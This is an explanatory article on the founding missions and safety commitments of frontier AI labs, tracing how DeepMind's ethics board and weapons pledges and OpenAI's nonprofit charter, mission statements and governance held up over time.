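# Founding missions and safety expectations of frontier AI labs, and how they held up

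## What labs promise, what they predict, and how either can be checked

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2010, their founders have publicly explained why the companies exist, what they would do to keep AI safe, and what they expected advanced AI to be like. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010. OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in promised donations. Former OpenAI staff, including siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, launched xAI in July 2023.

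The founders believed that machines with general, human-level intelligence were coming and could do great harm, an idea most AI researchers long dismissed. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he used to raise the subject with job applicants to see how they reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said the damage human-level AI could do to society was as hard to imagine as the benefit. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compared AI's possible impact to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and added, "we aren't confident it will go well". Musk had warned about AI since at least 2014, as Pastis recounted in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’* (2023). All of them went on to build the technology they were warning about, which makes their promises about how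 they would build it important.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but different groups have defined it more precisely in different ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared several definitions. The earliest of these, from 1997, requires systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and that could be used in industrial or military operations. In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels instead of a single threshold.

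The meaning of a promise to do something "before AGI" depends on how AGI is defined, and for some years OpenAI used two definitions. Billions of dollars can also depend on the choice. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from 2019 onwards. OpenAI's public definition concerned outperforming people at work, but the news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the contract's threshold was systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any announcement of AGI by OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* objected that nobody had published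 the panel's members or its criteria. In April 2026 new terms made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the clause was dead.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards it must have in place before proceeding with a model that has specified capabilities.

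### Four kinds of statement

People who argue over whether a lab "broke its word" are often talking about different kinds of commitments or claims, so it helps to separate missions, legal duties, safety commitments and predictions.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Short of something like a catastrophe, or an AGI whose gains went to a handful of owners, nobody could say when OpenAI had failed. OpenAI also wrote that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach the same outcome, so losing the race to build AGI would not count as failure either. DeepMind's mission is just as vague. TIME gave it as solving intelligence by developing AGI and then using that to solve humanity's problems, while Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, wrote of unlocking "answers to the world's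 biggest questions".

A legal duty is an obligation that a court or a regulator can enforce. Fortune (2026) explained in an article on OpenAI's restructuring that board members of a tax-exempt charity cannot take a share of its earnings. Bank records would prove a breach of that duty. Duties about purpose are harder to check. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and a fiduciary duty is, in law, an obligation to put someone else's interests first. Humanity cannot sue, and in the United States it is mainly state attorneys general who hold a charity to its purpose. The directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, have an even weaker duty. They must weigh the purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and they can claim to have done so for almost any decision.

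A safety commitment is a promise to do, or refrain from doing, something specific for the sake of safety. Most are voluntary, so no law enforces them. The best-known early example is also in OpenAI's Charter, which says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites this clause among the ways OpenAI had tried to align its own incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI would break the commitment if it kept competing with such a project, but whether a project is value-aligned and what its chances are would be matters for OpenAI to judge. The clause can also drop out of use. Altman (2026) restated the company's mission in *Our principles* without including the clause or mentioning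 the Charter.

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, so getting one wrong is a mistake rather than a broken promise. TIME reported that Legg had put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%, and the chance that he and others would have solved the alignment problem by then at 70%. Unlike most forecasts, these have dates, but neither outcome can prove a single 50% forecast wrong. Checking such forecasts takes a long run of them. If someone gives a 50% chance to each of twenty events and only two happen, that person was badly calibrated.

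Some statements fit more than one category. xAI's stated goal, to understand the true nature of the universe, looks like a mission. But Musk also offered it as a safety plan, in which xAI would make its AI "maximally curious" instead of explicitly programming morality into it, according to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI*, which cited Reuters. The mission therefore contains a prediction that curious AI will be safer, which seems hard to test without some measure of curiosity.

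### Where the evidence comes from

A lab's own documents are the best evidence of what it promised but weak evidence of whether it delivered, and they can change after publication. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced OpenAI's launch text on the day of release for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. In that copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words the next day. By June 2026, the version on OpenAI's site, still dated 11 December 2015, had "as possible" in place of "as is possible safely". The edit may only have been meant to tidy clumsy wording, but it removed the announcement's only use of any form of the word "safe", and the page doesn't note the change. Altman has since promised that OpenAI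 will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but checking that promise will require dated copies made by other people.

Journalists can report what a lab's public documents leave out. *Empire of AI* (2025), by Karen Hao, is the fullest attempt so far to do this for OpenAI. Hao spent three days inside the company in August 2019 and was, she told PBS, the first journalist to profile it (*New book ‘Empire of AI’ investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*). The book draws on correspondence, documents and about 300 interviews with some 260 people, according to Hendrix's interview with her, *Decolonizing the Future* (2025). About 90 of those people were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, and another 40 had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or the data company Scale AI. Altman would not talk to her. A reviewer for The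 Nation (2025) called her reporting on the company "forensic and comprehensive". Hao openly says that she first wanted to show the AI industry becoming a new form of empire, and then chose OpenAI's story to illustrate it. That thesis probably affected which interviews she used and how she framed them, but it is no reason to distrust the interviews themselves.

It may also have affected what she double-checked. Hao had written that a data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population, and she repeated the figure to Hendrix. Undark (2025) reported that Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, questioned it. Hao (2025) then found that a Chilean government document had labelled the town's water use in litres when the numbers were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. With the units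 corrected, the data centre could draw at most 5.33 billion litres a year, 1.05 times the residents' 5.10 billion. Hao published the arithmetic and accepted the criticism that a sense-check would have caught the error. Masley could find the error because the figure came from a public document, but readers can't check an unnamed employee's memory of a meeting that way.

Funding is another possible source of slant. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* described the Tarbell fellowship, which uses money from critics of AI to place early-career reporters in news organisations. People at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Semafor that the fellows answer to the newsrooms' editors. Advocates of faster AI development still believe the funding biases the coverage.

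*The OpenAI Files*, published in June 2025 by two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiles legal complaints, social media posts, open letters and press reports, over 200 sources by their own count. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that much of it was already public. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment. The groups were campaigning against OpenAI's plan to restructure, and in the Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the project's director accused OpenAI of "putting lives at risk". The collection is useful as an index, but each item is only as credible as the letter or complaint it cites.

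People who have left a lab know things that outsiders can't, but they may also have grievances or new employers that could bias their accounts. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the safety of superintelligence, wrote in 2024 that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". He was leaving for Anthropic, which is run by Dario Amodei, another critic of Altman. Others keep quiet about some of what they know because of exit agreements or unsold shares. Later sources may also repeat a former employee's account. Nolan's news article took the Amodeis' complaints about Altman from Hao's book, so treating the two as separate evidence would count Hao's interviews twice.

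Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, and a lawsuit can make public emails and diaries that nobody meant to publish. But lawyers ask the questions that help their clients, and the parties have their own stakes, as Musk did when he sued OpenAI while owning a competitor.

Outside audits are the least partisan source but often the narrowest. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave OpenAI a point for naming its web crawler but none on its largest public training datasets, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The score measures openness, so a lab that was candid about a reckless practice could still earn full marks. Auditors who test the models themselves depend on the lab for access.

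### The test and the verdicts

Six questions, asked in the same order, make it possible to compare a promise from 2015 with one from 2025.

1. What were the exact words? A paraphrase can lose a "safely".
2. When did the lab publish them? Later versions do not count as the original promise.
3. What conditions did the lab attach? OpenAI's promise to stop competing binds it only if a suitable rival comes close to AGI.
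4. Who could verify the outcome: anyone, an auditor, a court, or only the lab?
5. What happened, and on whose evidence?
6. What does the lab say in reply? Sometimes the reply is a better reading of the words than the critics' own.

The answers lead to one of five verdicts. For a prediction, "kept" means that it came true and "broken" that it did not.

- Kept: the deadline passed or the condition arose, and the lab did what it had said.
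- Broken: the deadline passed or the condition arose, and the lab did not.
- Rewritten before it was tested: the lab changed or dropped the words before they could bind it.
- Not yet tested: the deadline lies ahead, or the condition has not arisen.
- Too vague to judge: no event would settle the matter, so fair-minded people could look at the same facts and disagree for ever.

Larkfield is an invented lab. On 1 January 2024 its founders announce, "We will build AI that benefits humanity, and for the next two years we will devote 20% of our compute to safety research." Compute means computing power, and the figure matches OpenAI's real pledge to devote a fifth of its compute to superintelligence safety. Larkfield owns 50,000 chips in 2024 and 100,000 in 2025. Its safety team can use 10,000 of them in both years.

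The first claim, that Larkfield "benefits humanity", is too vague to judge, and more evidence would not change that. By the end of 2025, ten million pupils are learning algebra from Larkfield's model, and a fraud ring is using it to write letters to pensioners. The founders cite the pupils, and their critics cite the pensioners. The announcement gave no amount of benefit, no date, no way to weigh one group against the other, and no comparison with a world in which Larkfield never existed.

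Whether Larkfield kept its compute pledge depends on how the pledge is read. The safety team had 20% of the chips in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Over the two years that makes 20,000 chip-years out of 150,000, or about 13%, so the pledge of 20% looks broken. Larkfield replies that it meant 20% of the compute it owned on the day of the announcement, which is 10,000 chips, exactly what the team got. The phrase "for the next two years" supports the critics' reading. If the founders had written "20% of the compute we own today", Larkfield would be right. If they had replaced the figure with "substantial resources" in mid-2025, they would have changed the pledge before the two years ended and it could be tested.

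People could also disagree about what counts as safety research, but that disagreement too would be about particular projects and chips. Anyone with Larkfield's usage logs could do the calculation in an afternoon. Outsiders do not have the logs, so in practice they would have to wait for an auditor, a court order or a former employee.

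## DeepMind's ethics board and its attempt to stay independent of Google

DeepMind's founders wrote their main safety demands into a private contract when they sold the company to Google in 2014. Outsiders know about the contract from an investor, anonymous sources and former staff, and their accounts differ on how much power it gave DeepMind.

### What the founders asked for

Hassabis first presented DeepMind in public in August 2010, at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco. The company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for 1843 magazine. Hassabis expected AGI to master fields including cancer, climate change and macroeconomics.

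The founders also saw dangers, and Legg used to sound out job applicants about them. Mustafa Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to make Google accept an ethics and safety board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Hassabis had spent much of the previous year negotiating for DeepMind to use Google's money and computers while remaining a separate entity. The two sides also signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", drawn up by senior London barristers. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind built it.

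The founders reportedly also got a limit on military use. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned that year over Google's defence work, wrote that Google had promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. Turner was not at the company in 2014, but an interviewer once described much the same promise to Hassabis as a contract he had signed, and Hassabis answered without disputing it. The limit therefore likely existed, though its exact wording is unknown.

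Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian about three years after the sale that Google's offer had not been the best "in pure financial terms". He said DeepMind chose Google partly because Google promised a "neutral ethics and safety board". His account is second-hand, since he said he "wasn't privy to the details of the negotiations". But it fits Hodson's report that DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games, so the founders could afford to turn money down.

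Tallinn described the board's job as overseeing and advising DeepMind. Hodson's source described a body with legal control over AGI. That control would let the board block decisions it could only object to as an adviser.

### What became of the board

The public learned of the board through a leak to The Information. The Guardian asked Google and DeepMind about it several times and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a strong human Go player. Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well". He called it an internal board that was meant, for now, to educate its own members, and said it had done nothing major enough to announce. About a year later, DeepMind still would not name any members. A spokesperson said it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, and that getting them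 up to speed would take a lot of time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, telling the newspaper that the board was meant for long-term issues, so doing it well probably mattered more than doing it quickly. That was a fair point while AGI looked remote. But publishing the members' names and meeting dates would not have revealed any technology, and without them outsiders could not tell whether the board was slow or inactive.

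Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, later wrote more bluntly that there was one informal meeting in 2015, after which the companies effectively abandoned the board. Mowshowitz quoted his summary, a list of only a few lines, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026). Kirsch didn't say who attended. In 2019 a source close to both companies told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, which is compatible with Kirsch's version if the board existed mainly in name. Singh (2021) reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that by May 2021 an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. This may not have been the board that Google promised in 2014.

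DeepMind was more open about the board that oversaw its health work. In 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health, whose app, Streams, was meant to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse, and an Independent Review Panel to oversee it. DeepMind named the panel's members, who included the editor of The Lancet, and left them free to speak publicly, but they had no power to stop anything. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson he left because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight. They said Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this, and the panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that members' freedom to speak made the panel more radical than Bracken had expected.

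In November 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind Health into a new division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind told Hodson that no hospital contracts had moved yet, that none would without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use the data for "other Google products or services". The 2016 wording did not include "other", so under it Streams could not become a Google service and keep its patient data.

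### The talks on partial independence

DeepMind's senior managers wanted a stronger safeguard than a board, and they spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal revealed the talks in May 2021, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. According to Singh, the proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofit groups. Turner, who had read an account of the talks, said Hassabis aimed to keep a future AGI from being tied to Google's profits.

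Either structure might have fixed the main weakness of the ethics board, which was that, as a board inside Google, it depended on Google to bring it work. A separate organisation would have its own directors, who could refuse to hand over technology.

DeepMind was in a poor financial position to insist on independence. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million, while it billed £54 million to other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. If DeepMind had left Google's control, either outside backers would have had to cover losses of that size every year or Google would have had to keep funding it. DeepMind's leverage came from its staff. Hodson found that many of them felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. Google would rather employ them at arm's length than lose them to Facebook or Apple.

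In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. The Journal presented this as part of a wider effort by large technology companies to strengthen their control over AI research. Google had an obvious commercial motive, since it was DeepMind's sole shareholder and would have been giving up control of research it had paid for.

Mallaby's book is useful here mainly for Hassabis's own view of events. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Hodson asked for an interview several times but never got one, and relied on 25 mostly anonymous sources. Mallaby's book is weaker evidence of whether Hassabis was right, because Hassabis lost a long negotiation and has reasons to play down the loss.

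OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended what was left of DeepMind's separation from Google. AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models, but Mallaby concluded that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had taken to ChatGPT. Five months after the release, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to "significantly accelerate" its progress, as Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, Google DeepMind.

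### The weapons pledge

In 2018 Google dropped a military contract after employees protested against the use of AI in weapons. The AI Principles it published that year listed "Applications we will not pursue", including weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". According to Turner, Google also withdrew a bid for a $10 billion contract because of these principles, so for a time it seems to have given up business to follow them.

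The 2018 list still left Google a good deal of room. Under a contract called Project Nimbus, Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons makers, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Google held that contract while the list was in force. A general-purpose cloud service can pass a test about its "principal purpose" even if some customers use it to make weapons.

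In 2018, DeepMind and its three founders also signed a pledge from the Future of Life Institute, as did Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers. They promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The signatories wrote that they were holding themselves to this standard because there were no international laws against such weapons.

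On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing Google's new AI Principles, which dropped the earlier bans on weapons and surveillance. When an interviewer later asked whether he had compromised on the terms of the 2014 sale, he said no. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could assume democratic values would win out, and that Google needed to work with governments. He also said "Nothing's changed about our principles", explaining that the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits would "substantially outweigh the risk of harm".

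Turner objected that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. He is right that Hassabis's account doesn't fit the documents. Google's 2018 list ruled out certain uses no matter how large the benefits, and its 2025 principles do not. The more dangerous world may well be a good reason for the change, but it doesn't show that the policy stayed the same.

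Google did turn down some weapons work after the change. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, even though its entry had been successful. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg saw records that mentioned an internal ethics review.

Two months later Google signed a classified deal that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the terms reported in the press and quoted by Turner, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The parties agreed that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and Turner regards the "should not" wording as unenforceable. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one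 of eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Employees had tried to prevent the deal. About 250 signed a petition that Turner wrote to Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, and more than 600 signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse classified work. Dean joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. The New York Times reported that Google employees' part in the brief made some officials warier of relying on Google, so the protests may have slowed the deal.

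Several employees then resigned. A Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts, protesting that management had "lost its moral compass", according to Collins's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). Turner published his reasons for resigning in July. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on electricity grids, resigned in October over the American and Israeli military contracts. She told colleagues in a letter that she no longer believed their technology would do more good than harm. The BBC spoke to several others who had recently resigned or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

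### Hassabis's case for influence

After failing to win independence, Hassabis argued that formal control had been the wrong goal, saying, "Safety isn't about governance structures." In remarks that Kirsch quoted, he spoke of taking the energy that had gone into a "trustless negotiation" and putting it into "creating real trust". A trustless negotiation is one over terms that would hold even if the two sides stopped trusting each other.

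This argument has some merit. An independent DeepMind would have had no say over what Google Brain built or what Google sold. By staying, Hassabis came to run the lab that makes Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and he could raise a concern with Pichai directly instead of waiting for a board to meet. DeepMind already had a formal structure in the ethics board, but it achieved little because nobody used it.

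The Pentagon contract was a hard test of that influence. On 1 April 2026 Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for limits on military AI, with draft contract language and a review body to advise on deals. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account they never did, and Google signed the contract within the month. Turner admits that readers can't verify what he says about private conversations, and he doesn't know what Hassabis told Pichai. If Hassabis argued for binding limits, he lost, and if he didn't, his influence was not protecting what he had asked for in 2014. Mowshowitz wrote that he could have accepted Hassabis being overruled, though it would have shown that the strategy of steering Google was failing, but he blamed Hassabis for insisting that nothing had changed.

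Refusing might have hurt Google, given how the Pentagon had just treated Anthropic. That pressure helps explain Google's decision, but DeepMind's founders had wanted protection from this kind of pressure when they negotiated the sale.

This kind of influence also depends on who holds which job. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told staff that he was handing over daily operations to "focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president under Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Dean left the same day to start his own company. An enforceable contract would bind Google no matter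 who ran the lab, but Kavukcuoglu cannot inherit the trust that Hassabis built with Pichai.

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body within the US government that would evaluate frontier models and could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The proposal relies on a governance structure rather than on trust alone, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark unless he thinks such structures work only when they cover every lab.

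### Verdicts

- Solving intelligence and then everything else (2010): too vague to judge. The wording has also drifted. In August 2026 Kavukcuoglu told staff that the "mission to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity does not change", which is not how DeepMind put it in 2010.
- A neutral ethics and safety board (2014): broken. By Kirsch's account the companies effectively abandoned the board after one informal meeting, so it cannot have overseen DeepMind's work in the way Tallinn described. Five years after the sale its members' names were still not public.
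- The Ethics Board's control over AGI (2014): not yet tested, because Google has not announced that it has built AGI. Hassabis wrote in August 2026 that he felt AGI was "close at hand", so it may soon matter whether this part of the contract survived the merger.
- DeepMind as a separate entity (2014): broken in 2023, after Google had largely respected it for nine years outside the health business.
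- No military use of DeepMind's technology (2014): broken, if the reports of this term are accurate. If Hassabis privately released Google from it before the first military sale, "rewritten before it was tested" would be fairer.
- No link between patient data and Google's services (2016): rewritten before it was tested. DeepMind narrowed the promise to "other" Google services before any hospital contract moved.
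- No AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms (2018): rewritten before it was tested against the Pentagon contract, though Google had honoured it in 2018 at some cost. Google might have argued that Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, but since February 2025 it has not needed to.
- No part in lethal autonomous weapons (2018): not yet tested. Turner thinks that signatories cannot stay at Google and keep this pledge, and selling AI without an enforceable ban does look like a form of support. But there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put Google's AI into such a weapon, and because the work is classified, Google itself might not find out.

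## OpenAI's nonprofit mission, from the 2015 announcement to the 2026 trial

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their mission with a contract inside Google. OpenAI's founders, who did not want Google to reach AGI first, placed their mission in a charity. In 2026, a California jury heard three weeks of testimony about whether they had promised to keep it there.

### The founding texts

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed that the technology belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and that the people building it earn start-up-style pay if it worked. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit. It helps both sides, because it shows that Altman offered Musk a charity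 but was already planning for its staff to profit.

In its December 2015 announcement, OpenAI presented its nonprofit form as a reason to trust its research. It said that a lab free from financial obligations could "better focus on a positive human impact". The founders added that they believed "the goal and the structure are right". They did not say how long they would keep the structure, a point OpenAI's lawyers later stressed.

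OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. The word "nonprofit" does not appear in it. OpenAI wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to "minimize conflicts of interest" that could get in the way of broad benefit. It also warned that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less of its research. Anyone who joined after reading the Charter therefore had some notice that OpenAI would need more money and become less open.

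The Charter's definition of AGI, as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", is hard to measure against. "Most" could refer to jobs, tasks or wages, and OpenAI didn't specify whether physical work counts. For example, in an economy that pays 60% of its wages for desk work and 40% for physical work, an AI might outperform people at four-fifths of the desk work and none of the physical work. Measured by wages, that AI would cover 48% of all work and fall short of the definition, but it would qualify as AGI if only desk work counted, because it would cover 80% of that.

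### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to start helping it. The promise was meant to prevent a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If two labs are each a year away from AGI, each can get there sooner by testing less, and neither can slow down alone without giving the other the lead. The race would end if one dropped out and joined the other.

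OpenAI described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years and left the details to "case-by-case agreements". It also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Staying ahead makes it less likely that a rival will get close first.

OpenAI has never announced that a rival has triggered the promise, though its timing condition may already be met. In a 2026 interview, Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. If he meant it, he should also have thought that any rival a few months behind OpenAI had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since former OpenAI staff founded it with safety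 as its stated purpose. OpenAI could argue that it expects to build AGI first, or that Anthropic's values are not the right ones, but it has not yet had to make either argument because it decides for itself whether the promise has been triggered.

### Nine tax filings

American charities describe their mission each year in a public tax return, and the IRS can use that description to judge whether they still qualify for tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 and found that the mission statement had changed five times.

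| Tax years | Central wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity" | First version, with a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018–19 | The same | OpenAI dropped the sentence about sharing plans and working within a larger community |
| 2020 | The same | "Humanity as a whole" became "humanity" |
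| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | OpenAI would now build and deploy safe AI itself; before, it wanted to help the world do so |
| 2022–23 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity" | OpenAI added "safely" |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | OpenAI dropped "safely", and every other sentence of the statement |

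Press coverage focused on the loss of "safely". The word was in only two earlier returns, though Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that it was in all of them. The older returns did mention "safe AI technology", so the 2024 statement is the first with no reference to safety. Ebrahim, the management scholar who spotted the deletion, took it as an explicit signal that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safe products. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, he also expected it to be hard to hold directors accountable for safety if the mission did not mention it.

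The documents only partly support him. The 2024 wording is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which never included "safely", so OpenAI was replacing one of its existing mission statements with another. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, still refers elsewhere to AI "that safely benefits humanity". OpenAI's explanation, which Gioino quoted, was that the words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal".

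The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" seems more significant. The phrase came from OpenAI's launch announcement, and OpenAI repeated it in every tax return for eight years, including five in which it had outside investors. By the time Altman signed the 2024 tax return, OpenAI had given those investors ordinary shares.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing power and staff. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, which capped investors' returns. Microsoft first invested $1 billion, and its total investment had passed $13 billion by 2024. Ebrahim gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times its initial stake.

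The cap was meant to send very large profits to the nonprofit. As a simplified example, suppose one investor puts in $1 billion, with returns capped at 100 times that amount. If the company ends up with $50 billion to distribute, the investor gets all of it. If it ends up with $500 billion, the investor gets $100 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $400 billion. The cap would reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which its founders thought AGI might make it.

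OpenAI also promised that AGI would be "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and it excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use. In 2024, according to its tax return, the nonprofit had one employee and net assets of $14 million, while investors valued the business it controlled at $157 billion.

### The board fires Altman

In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg interviewer that the board could fire him and that this was important. On 17 November the board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

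The directors had the legal right to do this, but they couldn't sustain the decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal, now in doubt, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In their letter, they complained that the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The board was right under the Charter, in which OpenAI had written that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it. The company was therefore supposed to be expendable, but almost none of its employees accepted that.

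Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, lost their seats. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that both later testified about the decision at the trial. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI found that the board had lost trust in Altman, that concerns about product safety had not caused the firing, and that his conduct had not required his removal. Even if the firm was right about Altman, the episode showed that a board with only legal authority can lose to the employees and the main investor if they act together. OpenAI's later safeguards depend on the same kind of authority.

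### The public benefit corporation

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company without profit caps. That December it proposed that a public benefit corporation run the whole business while a separate charity worked on health care, education and science. The charity would have had no say over AI safety beyond a minority shareholder's vote.

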